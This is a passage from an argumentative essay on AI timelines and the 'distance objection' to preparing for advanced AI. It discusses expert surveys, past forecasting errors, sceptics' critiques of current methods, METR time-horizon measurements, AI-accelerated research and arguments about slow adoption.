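In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers by pooling both versions of the question. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance that it will be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. Adamczewski recommends quoting both figures instead of a single middle year. Individual respondents disagreed even more than that range suggests, and the middle half of them put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

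The effect of question wording weakens the case of anyone who cites 2047 as the date on which experts agree, and equally that of a sceptic who cites 2116. If rewording a question moves the answer by two generations, the respondents do not have a settled view about the date, and their answers cannot make anyone very sure that AGI is far off.

The response rate may also have skewed the results. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 completed the survey, and those already worried about AI may have been more likely to do so. In a discussion of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated how much this could matter. About 40% of respondents had put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. Christiano supposed that these worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest. Then if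 18 researchers in every 100 were worried, they would make up 40% of the replies, because 18 × 3 = 54 and the other 82 count once each. With a bias that severe, the true share of worried researchers would be about a fifth of the field, half the share in the survey. A similar bias could have made the forecast dates earlier, if people who think AGI is near are more willing to answer a survey about it.

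### What respondents said about danger

The survey's answers about extinction drew more attention than its predicted dates. The 5% median that Bengio cites for harm on the scale of extinction comes from the 2023 round, and AI Impacts' summary of that round reports that between a third and a half of respondents gave at least 10%. Even among the 68% of respondents who thought HLMI more likely to turn out well than badly, nearly half gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

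Newspapers turned this into headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised both the coverage and the survey. One respondent, machine learning researcher Tim van Erven, told the magazine that he regretted taking part because the questions invited speculation about extinction without describing how it would happen. Grace told the magazine that people are interested in what AI researchers think about these things. She answers the complaint about wording more directly in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, by pointing out that AI Impacts asked the question in four versions. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth.

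That reply answers the suspicion that a single loaded phrase produced the result, but not van Erven's objection, since researchers could make the same guess in response to four questions that all leave out the mechanism. The range of the answers supports him. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered one version, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. People with shared knowledge of a risk do not usually disagree this much about its size. Grace puts little weight on the exact percentage. Breezy Scroll repeats her remark to reporters that the important signal is that most AI researchers don't find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity.

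The survey is better evidence about whether people who think advanced AI is far off should be unconcerned. DailyAI reported that about 70% of respondents in 2023 wanted society to give safety research more priority than it had, and the share who wanted "much more" had grown greatly since 2016. The respondents were ordinary AI researchers, few of whom worked on safety. Their combined forecast was that HLMI was as likely as not to be more than two decades away, yet a large majority did not conclude that safety could wait.

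### The AAAI poll of 2025

Sceptics often cite a more recent poll, from a report on the future of AI research that AAAI published in March 2025. The panel of 24 experienced researchers behind the report polled the wider field and received 475 responses. Of the respondents, 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The question was about a method and did not mention a date. One researcher could answer "very unlikely" because they think AGI needs one more idea, which they expect someone to have within three years. Another could give the same answer because they think AGI needs ten more ideas and will take a century. The result is also compatible with the 2023 survey, since a date of 2047 leaves time for new ideas to appear.

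The question also did not cover what AI companies would do. No company has promised to restrict itself to the methods of early 2025, and a company disappointed by scaling has good reason to try something else. To get from the 76% to the distance objection's first premise, a sceptic must also assume that the missing ideas will come slowly, which may be true but which the panel was not asked about.

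### Predictions that came too early

AI researchers have a long history of overoptimistic predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a person can do. A few years earlier, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined this record more systematically in 2012, using 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found that experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and that both groups tended to predict it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. That is soon enough to be exciting, but the predictor will probably have retired by then. Émile Torres, a critic of the movement concerned about extinction from AI, raised a related objection to the AI Impacts survey, saying that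 polls of experts have a poor record in this area.

More recent predictions have also failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true, that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four that failed were:

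- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025
- OpenAI chief Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Five is a small sample, and well-publicized predictions are probably bolder than average. But the public hears most from these people, and listeners have good reason to discount their dates.

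In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) compares talk about AGI to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to keep rising in pitch. In Valentine's view, people always expect AGI soon, and when it fails to appear, they push the date back. Valentine does not deny that AI has advanced, and proposes that worried people reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in 2025.

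AI researchers' forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys have not followed this pattern, which would keep the predicted date the same number of years away in each survey. The even-odds date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The 2023 figure falls within the range that Armstrong and Sotala identified as suspicious, but the earlier surveys gave much longer estimates.

Early failures also changed how researchers talk. After the "AI winters", periods when funding and reputation collapsed because researchers had promised too much, academics grew wary of predicting anything. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes this caution from within the field and notes that it is now very hard to find concrete tasks that AI researchers are sure AI will not manage soon. Researchers may well have learned to predict advances later than they will happen. Dafoe and Russell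 give an example from physics, where Ernest Rutherford called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One anecdote cannot outweigh the failed predictions of Simon and his successors, so it matters whether recent forecasts have been too early or too late.

### Predictions that came too late

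Since early 2025, most forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they predict something within six months, readers should expect it in six to eighteen.

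| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
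| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most on both of the tests in the table, so the typical expert missed by more than he did.

The largest error was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts round of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such a result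 in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Company leaders do well in Todd's scoring and badly in the Forecast Ledger's because the two measure different things. The Ledger counts a prediction as missed if the date passes before the event occurs, however soon it follows, while Todd measures the size of the error. The size matters more to someone deciding whether to prepare. A warning that comes true a year late is still useful, but a forecast of 2054 for something that happens in 2026 would leave no time to prepare.

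There are reasons not to rely too heavily on Todd's article. He argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and he is assessing his own forecasts along with everyone else's. He chose most of the comparisons and made formal forecasts on only some of them. His own revenue figure of $225 billion by the end of 2026 looks too high. More importantly, the forecasts are about tests, sales and software tasks, not AGI. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on national output or employment. A sceptic can fairly say that, so far, forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would pass tests but correctly estimated how little effect this would have on the economy. A sceptic who says this, however, can no longer claim that technical progress is slow.

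### Panels and forecasting groups

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the most careful continuing survey, a panel polled monthly. The panel includes leading AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic about rapid change from AI, co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

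The panel expects slower progress than the companies do. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of its first results, leaders of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert gave only a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most resemble the panel's scenario of rapid progress, in which AI outperforms any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. That is well below even odds, but much higher than we would expect from someone who thought such AI was "hundreds of years" away.

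Panel members disagree sharply. The most bullish quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, while the least bullish quarter gave 30%. OpenAI's solution came within a year of the panel's first report. One outcome cannot prove either group wrong, because events with a 30% chance often happen, but it is some evidence for the more bullish group's view.

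Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, uses an unusually exact definition of general AI. A single system must pass as human in a long conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer expert questions, write programs, and assemble a complicated model car using a robot. In 2020 its users expected such a system in about fifty years. In December 2024 they gave it an even chance of arriving by 2031. A system that reasoned better than every scientist but could not assemble the car would not count, so on this question too, AI could become dangerous before the forecast date.

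The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, has moved its dates both later and earlier. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research in 2027. That November its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that his own expectation had moved to around 2030. By August 2026 he had moved partway back, giving an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it without human researchers than keep the best human researchers without AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the group's forecasters now thought this likely to happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

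An estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, prompted the last change. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, which is a wide range on which to base a date. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. A superhuman AI researcher is also narrower than AGI, since it need not be good at anything besides AI research.

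The group's date moved by three years and back within nineteen months, so critics can fairly call it imprecise, but this seems to do little to support the distance objection. All of the dates fall between 2027 and about 2030, and even a date ten years later would be well within the period that Ng once set aside as too remote to work on. According to Todd, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace of the group's 2025 scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period.

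### How much probability falls within ten years

Current forecasts range from 2027 to the next century, partly because people are forecasting different things. Without deciding who is right about the middle of that range, a reader can still ask how likely the late forecasters think it is that advanced AI will arrive in the next ten years.

In the 2023 survey, respondents asked about tasks gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the probability rises in a straight line between those points, it reaches 28% at the end of 2036. Removing the share for years that have already passed without HLMI leaves a chance of about 20% for the next ten years. Respondents asked about occupations gave a 50% chance only by 2116, but still gave a 10% chance by 2037. A similar calculation from Adamczewski's pooled figures gives about 8%. So even a person who expects full automation in the next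 century may also believe it has roughly a one-in-ten chance of happening within a decade. The respondents were also forecasting a higher bar than AGI, and they answered before the surprises of 2025 and 2026.

Someone who sees a one in ten chance of AGI arriving soon can still think it is probably far off. But when safeguards take 15 years to prepare, waiting is safe only if AGI is nearly certain not to arrive first, and a one in ten chance is too high for that.

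Some researchers do have that near-certainty. In the pooled 2023 answers, a quarter of respondents put the chance that AI would be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048 at 1% or less. For them the first premise of the distance objection holds, at least if they would say the same of AGI, and they need not give it up just because the average opinion differs. But they do need a reason for such confidence, and the usual one is that the methods behind today's systems cannot produce general intelligence, however much companies develop them.

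## The argument that present methods cannot reach general intelligence

The leading AI systems of 2026 grew out of large language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. Most respondents to the AAAI poll doubted that scaling up such methods would produce AGI. The best-known critics doubt it for different reasons, so strong evidence against one critic's argument may not affect another's.

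### Yann LeCun on world models

LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a person predict what an action will do. Someone about to pull a tablecloth out from under some glasses can imagine the result without having read about it. On this view, a system without such a picture can't plan either, because planning means imagining the results of different actions and choosing among them.

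In October 2026 LeCun told an audience in Seoul that any teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He granted that predicting the next word works very well in programming and mathematics, but he thinks most of the physical world is much harder to predict than language. At the end of November, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) on the portal 新浪网 reported his statement that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

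LeCun has supported this for years with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second. That makes roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, about as much as the text that goes into a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. But people who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and are no less intelligent, so the number of bytes can't be what matters. LeCun could answer that they learn about the physical world by touch and movement. But the leading models no longer learn from text alone. They also train on images and practise by writing programs and running them to see whether they work, so LeCun's statement could be true and still not apply to these models.

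He also had a mathematical argument against long plans, which he put forward in 2023. Let *e* be the chance that any one word sends an answer irreversibly off course. The chance that an answer of *n* words stays on course is then

(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *e* is one in a thousand and the answer runs to 5,000 words, the chance of success is under 1%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. But current models do recover from errors when they run a program they have written, read the error message and fix the fault, and they complete some tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. This part of LeCun's case has held up worst, while his claims about driving and robots have held up much better.

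LeCun has since tried to show that a model's size is not what matters. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, reports on a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero put online in October, in which a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. If that result holds up more widely, it supports LeCun's view of the method, but it hardly suggests that AGI is distant, since a world model that took fewer resources to build would bring AGI closer.

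LeCun himself is trying to find that route. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) includes an interview with him about the new company and the danger. Since he is working to build the missing world model, its absence can't be his whole reason for feeling safe.

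### Gary Marcus on unfamiliar problems

Marcus argues that neural networks handle problems like those in their training but become unreliable on others. In 1998 he published a small example in which he trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, which end in 1, it still put a 0 at the end. A child would have seen that the rule was to copy, but the network hadn't learned to copy the last digit because it had never needed to.

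Marcus expects much larger networks to fail in the same way, only less visibly, because more training data leaves fewer problems unfamiliar. He wants engineers to combine networks with programs that follow explicit rules. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) writes that machines still struggle with many things smart people can usually do, "like not make stuff up." Musk had just predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against it, and Musk did not reply. The following week Marcus conceded that superintelligence will presumably come eventually, so he disputes the date and the method.

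At the end of 2024 Marcus had set out ten challenges in an exchange with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. Ordinary people could do some of them, such as learning a new video game within hours, but others, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, would require exceptional ability. One challenge was to convert any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

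Mathematics has since produced the strongest evidence against Marcus. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same month OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how many steps it takes to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, and decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the true value is exactly 2.25. On December 4 OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026). The main result is proved in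 Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

No model could have found these proofs in its training data, because nobody had written them. The matrix result is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that models only recombine what people have said, since many researchers expected the exponent to be 2.

Marcus could reply that mathematics is the subject in which companies can most easily generate practice problems for their models. A program can check each attempted proof, so a model can work through millions of problems, and a new theorem may lie between things it has already practised. This reply is reasonable, but if a proof that eluded mathematicians for more than 160 years does not count as "outside the training", then a system can fail outside its training and still do much of what AGI was supposed to do.

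Some of the mathematical work is less original. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes AI-assisted searches for elliptic curves, equations whose "rank" measures how rich their rational solutions are. The searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, but relied on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

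### François Chollet on skill and learning

Chollet, an AI researcher formerly at Google, thinks most tests of AI measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. A chess program can beat every human and still be unable to learn draughts. Its skill came from its engineers or from a huge supply of practice games. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. If two systems become equally good at a range of unfamiliar tasks, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

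If this is right, a model could keep improving at every task companies train it for and still do badly at simple new tasks. Chollet built a series of tests called ARC-AGI to find out. The early versions are coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

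*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported in March that people could solve all the games and that the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified that result, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the same setup.

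A test setup is the software that shows the model the game, stores its notes and passes on its moves. Engineers who know a model's habits can present the game in a way that suits it, doing some of the adapting that Chollet wanted the model to do. So under his theory, the 70.3% score counts for more. But scores rose from under 1% to between 70% and 79% in eight months, and few people who cited the March result as evidence that AGI was far off can have expected that.

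A high score still doesn't prove general ability. Once a test is public, a company can build thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The questions may also leak into the training data. Chollet's theory allows for this, because it holds that training can produce skill without general ability. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise in scores came from such training, since companies don't publish their training data.

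Sceptics who make this argument risk explaining away every success, but Chollet has avoided this by saying what would change his mind. He wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, the trend is against the sceptics. The first ARC test, from 2019, went unbeaten for about five years. The second appeared in March 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it that May, and Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. The third went unbeaten for eight months, if the adapted setup counts. Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2025 that he had already shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five.

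### Emily Bender and Alex Hanna on the term "AGI"

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Hanna and the linguist Bender (2025) reject the question of whether present methods can reach general intelligence, because the term "AGI" has no precise meaning and "does not refer to any particular imminent technology." They support this with rival definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no one-sentence definition. A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profit, which a company might earn by selling ordinary software, while an AI capable of brilliant science might never earn that much.

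Bender also has an older argument about capability, which she made with Alexander Koller in 2020. They argued that a system which learns only from the form of language cannot learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on different islands, and learns to imitate their messages without ever seeing the things they mention. It then starts impersonating one of them. When the other is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

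Bender's argument seems to imply that language models will fail when a situation calls for more than plausible wording. But they now give sensible advice about bears and write programs that run. Bender may be right that they understand none of it, but the people who worry about AI are worried about what it does, and a program can break into a bank without knowing what a bank is.

The complaint about definitions is more useful. It is a good reason to distrust anyone who predicts AGI in 2028 without saying what would count, and an equally good reason to distrust anyone who says AGI is fifty years away. A person who accepts the complaint therefore can't use the first premise of the distance objection. Both sides would do better to argue about particular abilities, which several groups now measure.

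### How long a task AI can complete

METR collects tasks, mainly in software and machine learning research, and times skilled people doing them. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the human time at which its chance of success on the curve is 50%. A model with an eight-hour horizon may need only twenty minutes for a task that takes a person eight hours.

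The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles 3.33 times a year, which multiplies it by about 10 (2<sup>3.33</sup>). If the trend continues, the horizon will grow from 27 hours to about 272 hours by November 2027, or nearly seven working weeks. A second such year would bring it to about 2,700 hours, well over a working year. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR measured a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, and at that rate 27 hours would become only 89 hours in a year, just over two working weeks.

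Anyone who extrapolates like this assumes that whatever drives the trend will continue, including the rapid growth in spending on chips, and that longer tasks differ from shorter ones only in length. A seven-week project usually involves changes of plan and other people's opinions, which a task with a fixed answer leaves out.

The measurements become less reliable as the tasks get longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set, and had estimated the times for the rest. It put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a plausible range from 170 to 729. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimate for the next model, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. She had predicted in mid-January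 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought this much too conservative.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for failed human attempts and guessed times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would change the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by only about four months.

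A different objection applies to nearly all such graphs. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has a proper scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Nobody has shown that going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks is as much progress as going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks, even though hours look like a natural unit. The graph can therefore rise exponentially even if general ability does not, though the tasks AI can do would still have become much longer.

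### How AI does at paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. People judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, and that two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, met it on about 21%.

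This is roughly a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months. The best model still fails on nearly three projects in five, and a client would probably not rehire a freelancer with that record. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave six models some of the group's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

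OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents used by the company's staff completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

These results fall well short of a 27-hour horizon, since an agent that succeeds slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours has a horizon of a few hours at most. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) bases the best recent case against rapid timelines on this gap. Ramez Naam used models' scores on Epoch AI's general index of capability to estimate how long a task the best model of September 2026 could complete 80% of the time. His estimate was 26.7 hours, which he found to be 133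 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's internal data, so the internal figure would be about 12 minutes. He also found that the internal figure had grown much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's graph would predict.

Some of the gap may come from the tasks. Critics told Naam that some of the work employees give to agents may be impossible. If more than one task in five is impossible, or too vague for anyone to do, no agent can succeed 80% of the time. Employees may also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. These effects seem unlikely to account for a factor of 133, but they make the 12-minute figure a doubtful measure of ability.

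The gap also has a more basic cause, which is that much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, and this needs a quick and reliable way to recognise success. A model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can test a program or check a proof, but no such check exists for a good floor plan or a wise choice of research topic. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check.

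*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that perform like experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. Jaggedness is good evidence that AGI had not arrived by December 2026, but weaker evidence that AGI is far off, because the simple tasks on which models fail keep changing. ARC-AGI-3 was a collection of such tasks in March.

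In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) looks at the claims of people who expect superintelligence soon, and separates those about the direction of AI from those about its speed and scale. This distinction helps in judging the sceptics. Those who said that language models would never carry out long tasks or discover anything were wrong about the direction. Naam's evidence is about speed, where the sceptics still have a respectable case.

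### AI that speeds up AI research

If LeCun is right, AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet. How long it takes to find them depends partly on how fast research goes, and AI now does some of that research.

The effect can be large even if AI does only the routine parts. Suppose finding the missing ideas would take 20 years at the pace of 2024, and researchers would spend half that time writing code and running experiments and half deciding what to try. If AI makes the first half ten times faster and leaves the second unchanged, the work takes 1 + 10 = 11 years. If AI also doubles the speed of deciding what to try, it takes 1 + 5 = 6 years. Both are shorter than the 15-year lead time in the earlier example, so someone who was right that ideas were missing and would take 20 years to find at the old pace could still be wrong to wait.

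These numbers are invented, and experiments need chips as well as researchers, so a tenfold gain may be out of reach. The measured gains are smaller. METR found that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. This finding rests partly on Anthropic's own index of its models' abilities, on which progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused most of this speedup, but had no decisive evidence.

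Readers cannot check the reasoning very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Naam calls this irresponsible in a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the assessment to mean that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones without much human help, may be less than a year away. He relies on what he calls a naive extrapolation and on the fact that METR saw no bottleneck, though he allows that one may yet appear.

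The most likely bottleneck is deciding what to try, and METR has some direct evidence on this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and longtime sceptic of claims about AI, said he was not surprised. Yet METR rated the best recent designs "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier models had been clearly below it. AI still contributes little to this part of research, but the 11-year figure is based on the assumption that it will continue to contribute nothing, which already looks too cautious.

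## The argument that slow adoption and early warnings leave time to react

Someone can accept that AI research is moving very fast and still see no reason to hurry. On this view, the timing that matters is when AI begins to change life outside the laboratory. Hospitals, courts and factories adopt new tools slowly, so the argument goes, and people will have decades to see problems coming and deal with them one at a time. This version of the distance objection has held up better than the others after the results of 2025 and 2026 because it does not depend on a date for AGI, though it does require the effects to be slow and clear warnings to arrive before anything irreversible happens.

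### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its large effects on the economy and society will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI will matter little.

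They separate invention, innovation and adoption. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products, and Narayanan's slides for the World Bank give the example of an AI code editor. Adoption is the decision to use a product, after which organisations still have to rearrange their work around it. Different factors limit how fast each stage can go. Suppose a method takes 2 years to invent, 3 to turn into a product and 20 to spread. If AI makes invention ten times faster, the total falls only from 25 years to 23.2.

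Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. Their main example is a tool that the health records company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within days. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Testing can't cover every condition in which a complex model will be used, so careful institutions stick to simple models. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of AI to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether an offender will reoffend, and most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

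The sepsis example also counts against the argument. Hospitals were already using the tool on patients when its faults were discovered, so in this case adoption had outpaced testing.

Driverless cars improve through a loop in which better software allows more driving and more driving yields better data. That loop has taken more than two decades because a mistake can kill someone. The program AlphaZero used a similar loop to teach itself chess in hours, because losing a game harms no one. Even harmless products can spread slowly. The publisher O'Reilly cites Narayanan's example of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In 2025, under 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users used them daily.

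Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to plan for whatever follows this long adjustment. They compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

### How fast people take up AI

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, beginning with slow adoption. It thinks they looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may still lack a good sepsis predictor, but one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A hospital that buys a prediction tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, while a doctor can just start using a chatbot. Another study found that the share of legal professionals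 using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year.

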